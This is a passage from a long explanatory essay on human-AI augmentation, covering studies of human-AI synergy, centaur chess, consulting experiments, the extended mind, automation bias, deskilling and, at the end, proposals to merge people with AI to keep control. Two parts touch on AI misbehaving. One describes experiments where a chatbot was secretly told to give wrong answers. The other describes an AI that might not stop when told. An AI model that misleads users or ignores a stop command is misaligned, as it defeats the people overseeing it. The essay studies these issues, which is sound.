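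Hampson and colleagues avoided this problem by recording activity from the patient's own brain. But the image was on the screen during the stimulation, so the implant only helped the patient retain what they were seeing. The method cannot give a patient a memory of something they have never encountered.

The closest experiment to a transfer between brains was done in rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded patterns of brain activity from trained rats and used them to stimulate other rats, which then coped better with unfamiliar delays in a memory task. This shows that a pattern from one brain can be useful in another, but it is still a long way from teaching a rat a task it has never seen, and much further from giving a person a language.

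### When the machine supplies the reward

Talwar's rats followed rewards, and the operator decided where those rewards led, even into brightly lit open areas, which rats instinctively avoid. Talwar agreed that the ethics needed debate, but told Clarke, in *Here come the Ratbots*, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts". He added that without their backpacks, they behaved like any other rats.

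Clarke compares the method to ordinary experiments in which animals work for food. The comparison is fair up to a point, since Yu and colleagues also controlled what their rats wanted by keeping them thirsty. But thirsty rats need water and stop looking for it once they have drunk enough. Reward stimulation can attract a rat to a dangerous place without meeting any need. It also overrode the rats' instinct to avoid bright light.

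None of the human studies described here used reward to steer people. If one did, a person could fairly easily notice a cue, such as a touch on an empty hand, recognize that it came from the implant, and ignore it. But a reward might feel like growing enthusiasm for whatever she was doing, and she could probably find ordinary reasons for it. People with Parkinson's disease have occasionally become elated or impulsive after a change in their brain stimulation, and relatives sometimes notice before the patient does. Those changes were side effects, but they show that a person can mistake the effect of stimulation for her own mood.

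Reward stimulation could still serve a person's own goals. A patient recovering from a stroke might ask for it to help her keep up tedious walking exercises. She would have set the goal, and the machine would supply only motivation. But if the program began rewarding something she had not chosen, such as using the device for longer, her enthusiasm would be poor evidence that she agreed, because the device had produced it.

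She would have better ways to check than a rat does. She could write down her aims before stimulation began, compare them with a record of what the device had rewarded, and ask someone without an implant to look at both. Her doctors could also switch the reward off for a few days and see whether she wanted to continue. If she no longer did, that would be a strong sign that the device had been driving her choice. If she continued, that would be weaker evidence that the choice was her own, since Wu's rats also kept to their taught route after the rewards stopped.

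## Do people with AI outperform either alone?

The Zhejiang researchers compared their computer-aided rats with unaided rats and with the algorithm alone. The same two comparisons can be made for people who work with AI through a screen. If a person does better with AI than without it, researchers call the gain "human augmentation", a narrower sense of "augmentation" than Engelbart's. Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve, because the person and AI together have to outperform whichever of them does better alone.

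Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, an AI reads 90 correctly, and the doctor reads 86 correctly when she can see the AI's answers. If the law requires a doctor's verdict, six more patients get a correct reading because of the AI. But four fewer get one than if the AI had worked alone, so involving the doctor made the results worse if that was an option.

### How a person can make a good system worse

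The 86 could arise if the doctor corrects five of the AI's ten errors but also overrules nine of its 90 correct answers, since 90 + 5 − 9 = 86. This sounds like competent supervision, because she has caught half of the AI's errors and accepted nine-tenths of its correct answers.

A person improves on the AI only by correcting more errors than she introduces. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and the person corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and spoils a fraction *w* of its correct answers, the condition is

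(1 − *p*)*c* > *pw*, or *c*/*w* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

To improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. She is only five times as likely (0.5 against 0.1). At the same rates, she would improve on an AI that reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, because she would correct 10 of its errors and spoil 8 of its correct answers, leaving 82 right. She breaks even with an AI that is right about 83 per cent of the time. For synergy, the joint result must also be better than hers alone.

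The possible gain depends on whether the doctor and the AI make different mistakes. If the doctor's 20 errors and the AI's ten are independent, both are wrong on only two scans, so someone who always knew which to believe would get 98 right. If the doctor misreads all ten scans that the AI misreads, nobody can get more than 90 right by choosing between their answers.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare different kinds of score, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

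The combinations beat the unaided person by 0.64 on average but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. If the better partner averages 80 points and the typical spread is 10, a *g* of −0.23 puts the combination at 77.7. The average hides a lot of variation:

- In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost 0.27 against the better partner.
- In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it gained 0.19. Only 34 results were of this kind, and the gain could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was reliable.
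- When the person was better than the AI, the combination gained 0.46 over the person.
- When the AI was better than the person, the combination lost 0.54 against the AI.

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. An AI recognized fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the combination 90. To improve on an AI with 73 per cent accuracy, people have to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. They managed this with the birds but not with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the averages don't establish it, because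 tasks that people are good at may differ in other ways.

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The results therefore mostly concern advice from AI, which is one way to combine people and AI. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

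Explanations of the AI's answers made no reliable difference overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, may explain why. Most of the studies did not tell participants whether their answers had been right. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they did not. Someone who never finds out which hotel reviews were fake cannot learn which explanations to believe. But the studies also differed in other ways, so the effect of feedback still needs to be tested in an experiment.

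### Results with generative AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models and used systems that sort cases into categories. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It draws on almost entirely different studies.

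| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Gain over the unaided person | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Difference from the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

The loss relative to the better partner looks larger in the newer estimate, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show that it has grown. When unusual experiments are excluded, the newer estimate shrinks to −0.20. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though this too was a comparison between studies.

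The most encouraging result of 2024 is less certain for generative AI. In the newer studies, people working with AI clearly outperformed people working alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. Synergy requires beating the stronger partner alone, so there was no clear synergy when the person was stronger.

AI agents did most of the work on the new analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did a model from a different company. That model found no incorrect averages or sample sizes, but it disagreed with 17 per cent of the decisions on which papers to include, mostly because it could not open the full text. These checks are small, and different models may make the same mistakes. A more basic limit is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so nobody can tell whether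 the person helped in the other 397.

Recent papers can also describe old systems, because peer review is slow. Individual trials help to fill the gap, though few compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* describes a trial in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published results in social science and find errors in the code. Teams assisted by ChatGPT did no better than teams without it, and teams led by ChatGPT did worse. e-Discovery Team's *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study* reports on research in which people produced better work than AI agents but the agents were much faster. Dividing the steps between them according to these strengths improved efficiency by 68.7 per cent, but this does not show that the result was better than a person's.

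AI may already be the stronger partner for some kinds of work. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and human economists estimated the same causal effects. Their typical estimates were similar, but the economists produced more extreme ones. AI reviewers ranked three AI systems above the economists. The reviewers may favour work that resembles their own, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the estimates. Grundl did not test economists working with the AI systems.

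### Chess from Advanced Chess to correspondence play

Chess players have been combining human and machine judgement for much longer. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world's leading player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The following year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov at what he called Advanced Chess, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3, whereas Kasparov had won 4–0 when they played without computers a month earlier. The machines apparently helped the weaker player more, since both men could now avoid tactical mistakes. But neither played against a computer working alone, so the match did not test for synergy.

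Freestyle chess tournaments allowed teams to use any programs and any number of people. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first major one in 2005 with three computers, against opponents who included grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *The Rise and Fall* notes that people sometimes call this "Kasparov's law". One tournament victory is weak evidence for a law, since luck can also decide a few games.

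Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, compared many more games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error per move. The computers with the smallest errors played in matches that generally allowed more thinking time, which may have put the teams at a disadvantage in this comparison. The teams were competitive with the computers of their day, but Regan's results don't establish that they were better.

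Engines have since become far stronger than any person, and ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* dates the end of any real contest to about 2005. People who want to contribute alongside engines now mostly play correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may use engines. ChessBase describes research into openings as joint work by player and engine. A player in the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine?* wrote that openings that engines misjudge "have become rare, but they still exist". However, both sources have a stake in the view that players still contribute, because ChessBase sells databases to them and the forum player admitted that correspondence chess would be futile if they didn't.

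The person's contribution is hard to measure because most games between strong correspondence players end in draws. Suppose a player's choice of openings wins one game in 50 against the same engine running alone, and every other game is a draw. After 100 games the player would have two wins, which could easily be luck. A fair test would need hundreds of games, with the same engine, computer and thinking time on both sides. If people still help, they do so by choosing the opening, the engines and the positions that deserve longer analysis. Someone who regularly overruled a modern engine's moves would almost certainly play worse.

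### Centaurs and cyborgs among consultants

Freestyle players called their human-computer teams "centaurs", after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) applied the word to office work after an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

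About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The peer-reviewed version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated 32 per cent higher. The 2023 version had put the gain in quality above 40 per cent. Specialists in footwear design, who judged only the creativity of the first ideas, saw a gain of 12 to 14 per cent. As in Kasparov's match, the weaker performers gained more. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that consultants who had done worse on a preliminary task improved by 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the others.

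The other consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with staff pointed to a different answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would make a mistake. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also received the introduction. Graders still found the AI users' advice more coherent and persuasive, even when it was wrong.

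Consultants using GPT-4 therefore did worse than consultants working alone on a task that people did better than the AI. They did not know this about the task, and the AI's fluent answers gave them little reason to suspect it. But the case was designed to mislead GPT-4, so we cannot infer from the result how often ordinary consulting work would mislead it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues then studied the working methods of people who used GPT-4 and still found the right answer. "Centaurs" gave some tasks to the AI and did the others themselves. "Cyborgs" worked with it on the same small step, for instance by starting a sentence and letting the AI finish it. This use of "cyborg" is almost the opposite of the 1960 one, because these consultants had to attend to the AI constantly. Because the researchers chose people who had already succeeded, they could not tell whether either style had caused the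 success.

A later study, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), also covers people who hand the whole job to AI. It describes how 244 consultants used GPT-4, based on nearly 5,000 exchanges with it. The number of consultants and the task match those of the AI users in the brand case, so the study appears to re-examine the same people rather than report a new trial with a newer model.

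| Style | Share | Who decides | Quality of work | Reported effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | The person chooses what to do and how | Most accurate, persuasive | Learned more about business |
| Cyborg | 60% | The person chooses what to do, the AI largely how | Less accurate, about as persuasive | Learned to use AI better |
| Self-automator | 27% | The AI largely determines both | Less accurate, least persuasive | No gain |

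*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one request, and 44 per cent of them submitted the answer unchanged. Cyborgs often asked the AI to check its own work, but its confident justifications sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. Asking the same model again is a poor check because it may repeat the mistake.

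The accuracy ranking is limited evidence of which style works best. On a case designed to mislead GPT-4, people who rely on it least are likely to do best. Self-automators might have done well on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 was good. The consultants also chose their own styles, so the centaurs may already have been better at this kind of problem. Although the centaurs were the most accurate of the AI users, they did not necessarily beat the consultants who had no AI.

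The claims about skill rest on a task that lasted at most an hour. That is long enough to learn a formula or a better way to phrase a request, but not to gain or lose professional expertise, so longer studies are needed to test whether people lose skills by relying on AI. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *3 ways to use AI* that self-automators may be more common elsewhere, because these consultants were diligent and knew researchers were observing them.

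### How better AI changes the conditions

People can add more when their mistakes differ from the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI may contribute little independent information, and recommends deciding when people should form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the scan example, the doctor could write down her reading first. As the AI improves, people have fewer errors to correct. They can fix at most ten answers in 100 when the AI gets 90 right, and only one when it gets 99 right, though fixing that one may still justify the effort if it is a missed tumour.

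As the AI improves, knowing when to defer to it becomes more important and harder to learn. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the doctor must be more than 99 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer to improve on its accuracy. If she kept her old habits, she would reduce its accuracy to about 90 per cent. She would probably overrule it less often as her trust grew, but she might then miss more of its errors. She would also get less practice at spotting them. If she reads 20 scans a day, an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about two errors a day, while the better one makes about one every five days.

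An AI that estimates its own uncertainty could make this easier. Suppose it marks 20 of the 100 scans as uncertain, and these contain eight of its ten errors. If the doctor reviews only those 20, with the same habits as before, she corrects four errors and spoils about one correct answer. The result is about 93 correct readings instead of 86. This works only if the AI's uncertainty estimates are a good guide to its errors, because she never sees the two errors it did not mark.

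Dividing the task is the best option when each partner is clearly stronger on one part. Suppose a report requires interpreting what a client wants and doing a calculation. The person gets the interpretation right 95 per cent of the time and the calculation right 70 per cent of the time, and the AI's rates are the reverse. If the errors are independent, either alone gets both parts right in about 67 per cent of reports, but they get both right in 90 per cent if each does the part they are better at. If a new model gets each part right 97 per cent of the time, it gets both right in 94 per cent of reports alone, and leaving the interpretation to the person would lower that to 92 per cent.

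The person's role can also change from producing work to checking it. An account in Fortune (2025) describes junior lawyers who used to spend days researching and drafting memos. They now vet drafts written by AI and remain responsible for their accuracy. This saves time, but checking may be the part of the work where a person finds it hardest to improve on AI. The person's advantage lasts longer when they know something the AI doesn't. For example, only T15 can confirm which sentence he meant, however good the language models in his implant become.

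Organizations can test whether a combination works by comparing the person, the AI and both together on the same tasks. They would need to repeat the comparison when they change models. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organizations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomized experiments. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven work tasks, both as workers and as helpers. On five of the seven, the model that did the work best alone was not the best helper, so a company that buys the most capable model may not get the most useful assistant.

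## Relying on a tool without checking it

Someone who consults a tool every day may stop checking its answers against her own judgement and act on them as she acts on her memories. Some philosophers think such a tool has become part of her mind. If they are right, her habit of acting on its answers without checking them helps make it part of her mind, but also makes its errors hard for her to notice.

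### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compared two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as memory guides hers.

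Clark and Chalmers gave another example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, most people would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

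They named four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They considered the fourth debatable, because a person might acquire a belief without ever consciously accepting it. A guidebook that someone opens once fails the first. They expected the Internet to fail several, except for people who were unusually skilled with computers, dependent on them and trusting.

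### Causing a thought and being part of it

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, that a thing can cause or support a process without being part of it. The heart keeps blood flowing through the kidneys, for example, but it doesn't filter the blood. In the same way, Otto's notebook may help him remember without being part of his remembering. Adams and Aizawa also argued that brain states have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper means something only because people have agreed how to read it.

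Clark replied that Otto and the notebook together form a system that remembers. He said he had never claimed that a notebook thinks, or that an object starts to think when a thinker uses it, just as a single nerve cell doesn't think. He also doubted that every part of a thought needs a meaning of its own, since people can reason with an imagined diagram whose symbols depend on convention.

This reply clears Clark of a simple confusion, but it doesn't settle which systems count as minds. The answer matters little for oversight, where the important feature is the third one, automatic acceptance. If the address in his notebook is wrong, Otto will go to the wrong street whether the notebook is part of his mind or only informs it.

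### Trusting a tool and checking it

To oversee a tool, a person must question its output at least sometimes. The more automatically she accepts that output, the less she oversees the tool while using it. Clynes and Kline required a cyborg's devices to work without the person's attention, which leads to the same conflict between automatic use and oversight.

She can partly avoid the conflict by checking at another time. Otto judged each entry when he wrote it, so when he trusts the notebook he is relying on that earlier check. People can also accept information automatically but doubt it when something seems wrong. If Inga finds a car park where the museum should be, she will doubt her memory, and Otto can doubt his notebook for the same reason. How well either approach works depends on the tool.

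| | Otto's notebook | Navigation app | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | On unfamiliar journeys | Depends on the user |
| Easy access | Yes, except in the dark or the shower | Needs a charged phone | Usually needs a connection |
| Automatic acceptance | Yes | Usually | Common in experiments |
| Acceptance in the past | Otto wrote the entry | The driver has not checked the map | The answer is often new |
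| Sign of an error | The wrong building | A road that contradicts the screen | Often none |

A driver using a navigation app can see that a road is closed, but she can't tell that the app has chosen a slower route unless she compares it with another. A language model's errors are even harder to notice. The model composes many of its answers on the spot, so nobody has approved them beforehand, and a wrong date can look exactly like a right one.

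The company that makes the model can also change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. A forger would have to imitate Otto's handwriting, but an altered model can write as fluently as before. Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, when someone relies on a model as Otto relies on his notebook, a company that secretly changes the model's answers is doing something close to tampering with that person's memory.

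New Scientist reports that Clark regards extending our minds into objects such as shopping lists and photo albums as neither good nor bad in itself. He accepts that offloading can lead to more offloading, and he is concerned about generative AI and other online services, because people who extend their minds into these services become vulnerable if, for instance, a power cut makes them unavailable. That danger is real, but a model's errors are harder to notice than a power cut, because a model that is working normally gives no warning when it is wrong.

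*Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes another claim of Clark's, that the human organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. That describes Otto, who decides where to go and writes the notebook entries himself, but hardly someone who pastes a question into a language model and adopts the reply.

### Accepting answers that are wrong

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People with the aid tended to miss events that it did not report. They also followed its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

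In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish offloading from "cognitive surrender". Someone who uses a calculator offloads the arithmetic but still decides what to calculate and what the result means. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's judgement as their own with hardly any scrutiny.

They tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

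Compared with working without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. According to an Ars Technica article excerpted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent.

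Accepting the chatbot's answers may have been reasonable. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, access to it raises average accuracy when 25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), that is, when it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A user can therefore gain from the chatbot on average even if they catch none of its errors.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it.

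Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 per cent. Some people must therefore have answered wrongly with AI when they would have been right without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, people with AI and money at stake declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions and got 16 per cent right, so they got about 76 per cent wrong. That implies an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, mainly because they declined much more often.

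These results would probably be less extreme with an AI that was usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test one. Neither set of experiments shows a loss of skill. Participants had access to the AI for only a short session, and small payments were enough to make people consult it less and get more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changed people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to.

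### Evidence on loss of skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a decline in skill among experienced doctors. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics turned the system on or off depending on the date.

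In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations.

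However, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The results from days with AI also suggest that something besides the doctors' unaided skill changed. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, more than on days without AI but no better than before the system arrived. If only their unaided skill had declined, we would expect the AI to make up for more of the loss. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

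Fortune reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the fall in detection and suspected over-reliance. If he is right, the doctors may still have been able to see adenomas as well as ever but looked less carefully. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

In another widely reported study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. One group used a language model, one used a search engine and one used no tools. The language model group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. Their connectivity was still reduced in a fourth session, when they wrote without the model, which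 fits the paper's idea that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

Only the fourth session could show a lasting effect, and 18 people completed it, including those who switched in the opposite direction. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the study needed about 159 participants. They also found that its results section and its discussion disagree about which group quoted more accurately in that session. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tools, so using an external tool did not by itself impair memory. People also naturally remember less of a text they did not write. The study is reasonable evidence of lower effort during the task, but weak evidence of a loss of ability.

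Students may have more to lose than experienced doctors, because they may never learn the skill. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI is likely to replace some of students' own thinking. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained.

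These test results are the best sign of lasting harm, because the tests were supervised and came later. But nobody assigned the students to use or avoid ChatGPT, so other changes over those years may have contributed. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a possible cycle, still a hypothesis, in which students delegate work, become less able to do it and so delegate more. It found that neither seniority nor experience with AI automatically made students use AI more responsibly.

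### When it is safe to let a skill lapse

People have long worried about losing skills to tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates retells a warning that writing will make people forgetful. Few people today can recite a long poem, but hardly anyone thinks we should give up books to regain that ability. By this reasoning, AI is only the latest tool to make some skills unnecessary.

The reply is right about many skills. Losing one does little harm if the tool's failures are obvious and people can wait for a repair or manage another way. For example, a person who can't light a fire without matches will notice at once if the matches are wet.

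Losing a skill is a bigger problem if people need it to catch mistakes in the tool's output. Suppose someone multiplies 427 by 784 on a calculator but types 42.7 instead of 427 and gets 33,476.8. To notice the mistake, she needs to estimate that the answer should be about 400 × 800, or 320,000, but she doesn't need long multiplication. Schools can therefore spend less time on long multiplication if they keep teaching estimation.

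In other work, catching a tool's errors takes the same skill that people hand over to it. A doctor has to look for growths herself to find the ones an AI has missed. To notice a bad argument in a model's memo, a manager has to follow the argument and know something about its subject.

Good overall results can hide a decline in a person's skill. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of 100 growths. An AI finds 90, and she catches half of the ten it misses, for a total of 95. If her skill declines until she catches only a fifth of those ten, the total falls to 92. The hospital's results would still be better than before it had the AI, even though missed growths had risen from five to eight.

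### Remedies

Regular practice without the tool is an obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The Polish doctors, however, performed 648 of the 1,382 later examinations, or 47 per cent, without AI. If AI did cause the decline, this much unaided work did not prevent it.

Practice probably works better with feedback, because a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out. A clinic could have a colleague review some recordings and tell her what she overlooked. This takes the colleague's time, but it measures the doctor's unaided skill and helps maintain it.

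A user who answers before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. If she doesn't know, she could write that down before a fluent reply makes her feel that she does. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people disliked the most effective designs, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

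A user who answers first may also defend her own mistake against a correct AI. Answering first takes time too, so it suits decisions where an error would be serious and she knows enough to form a view. It makes little sense for looking up a train time. In teaching, it also lets students practise the skill, whichever answer turns out to be right.

Rewards and feedback also help, but only partly. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants overrode the AI's wrong answers much more often when they earned money for accuracy and were told immediately whether they were right. Even so, faulty AI made them less accurate than people who had no AI. Immediate feedback is also hard to arrange outside an experiment, because organizations use AI to get answers they don't already have.

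An organization can test whether its staff are still checking a tool's work by planting errors for them to find. Airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and record whether the screeners notice. A hospital could show staff recordings in which the AI's marks leave out known growths, and an office could plant errors in drafts that its staff are supposed to check, as long as someone removes them before the drafts go out. Staff may resent the tests, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. But the tests would also give staff a reason to keep looking even when the AI is nearly always right.

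## Three proposals to keep people in control by joining them to AI

Planted errors can show whether staff still check a tool's work, but only if the staff can find them. If AI systems become much better and faster than people at most kinds of thinking, nobody may be able to check them unaided. Some have therefore proposed joining people to AI more closely. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, want to connect AI to the brain. Two researchers proposed in 2023 that people steer language models by hand, one passage at a time. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has tested using AI to help people supervise AI.

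### The case for merging

Musk has argued for years that brain implants could stop AI from leaving people behind. His argument has four premises:

1. AI will far outstrip unaided people.
2. People's influence will depend on how fast they can communicate with AI.
3. Implants can raise that speed enough.
4. The joined person's own goals will still govern.

At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, Musk said that AI would leave people behind even if it were benign, but that a fast interface would let them "go along for the ride".

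Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should form one team whose members care about each other's well-being. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He said it could involve electrodes in the brain or just close friendship with a chatbot, so his argument does not depend on communication speed.

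Altman's proposal depends on the merged team having shared goals, and joining two parties doesn't guarantee that. People belong to one species and still fight wars. His own examples also show how connection to software can weaken people's control over their behaviour. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he found it very hard to resist the algorithms' influence on him.

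Altman has not dropped the idea. He wrote in a later post that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The two positions are compatible if a merge counts as augmentation, but Engelbart's augmented architect stayed separate from the computer and could walk away from the screen.

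### Does influence depend on speed?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with Musk that AI could far outstrip people, but they disagree about what a brain implant would add. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom criticized implants as a route to greater intelligence.

Communication speed is a poor measure of influence. A judge can halt a building project with one short order because the builders and the police will act on it. Similarly, a person can control an AI system with very little information if it reliably stops when told to, and sending the command faster won't help if it doesn't.

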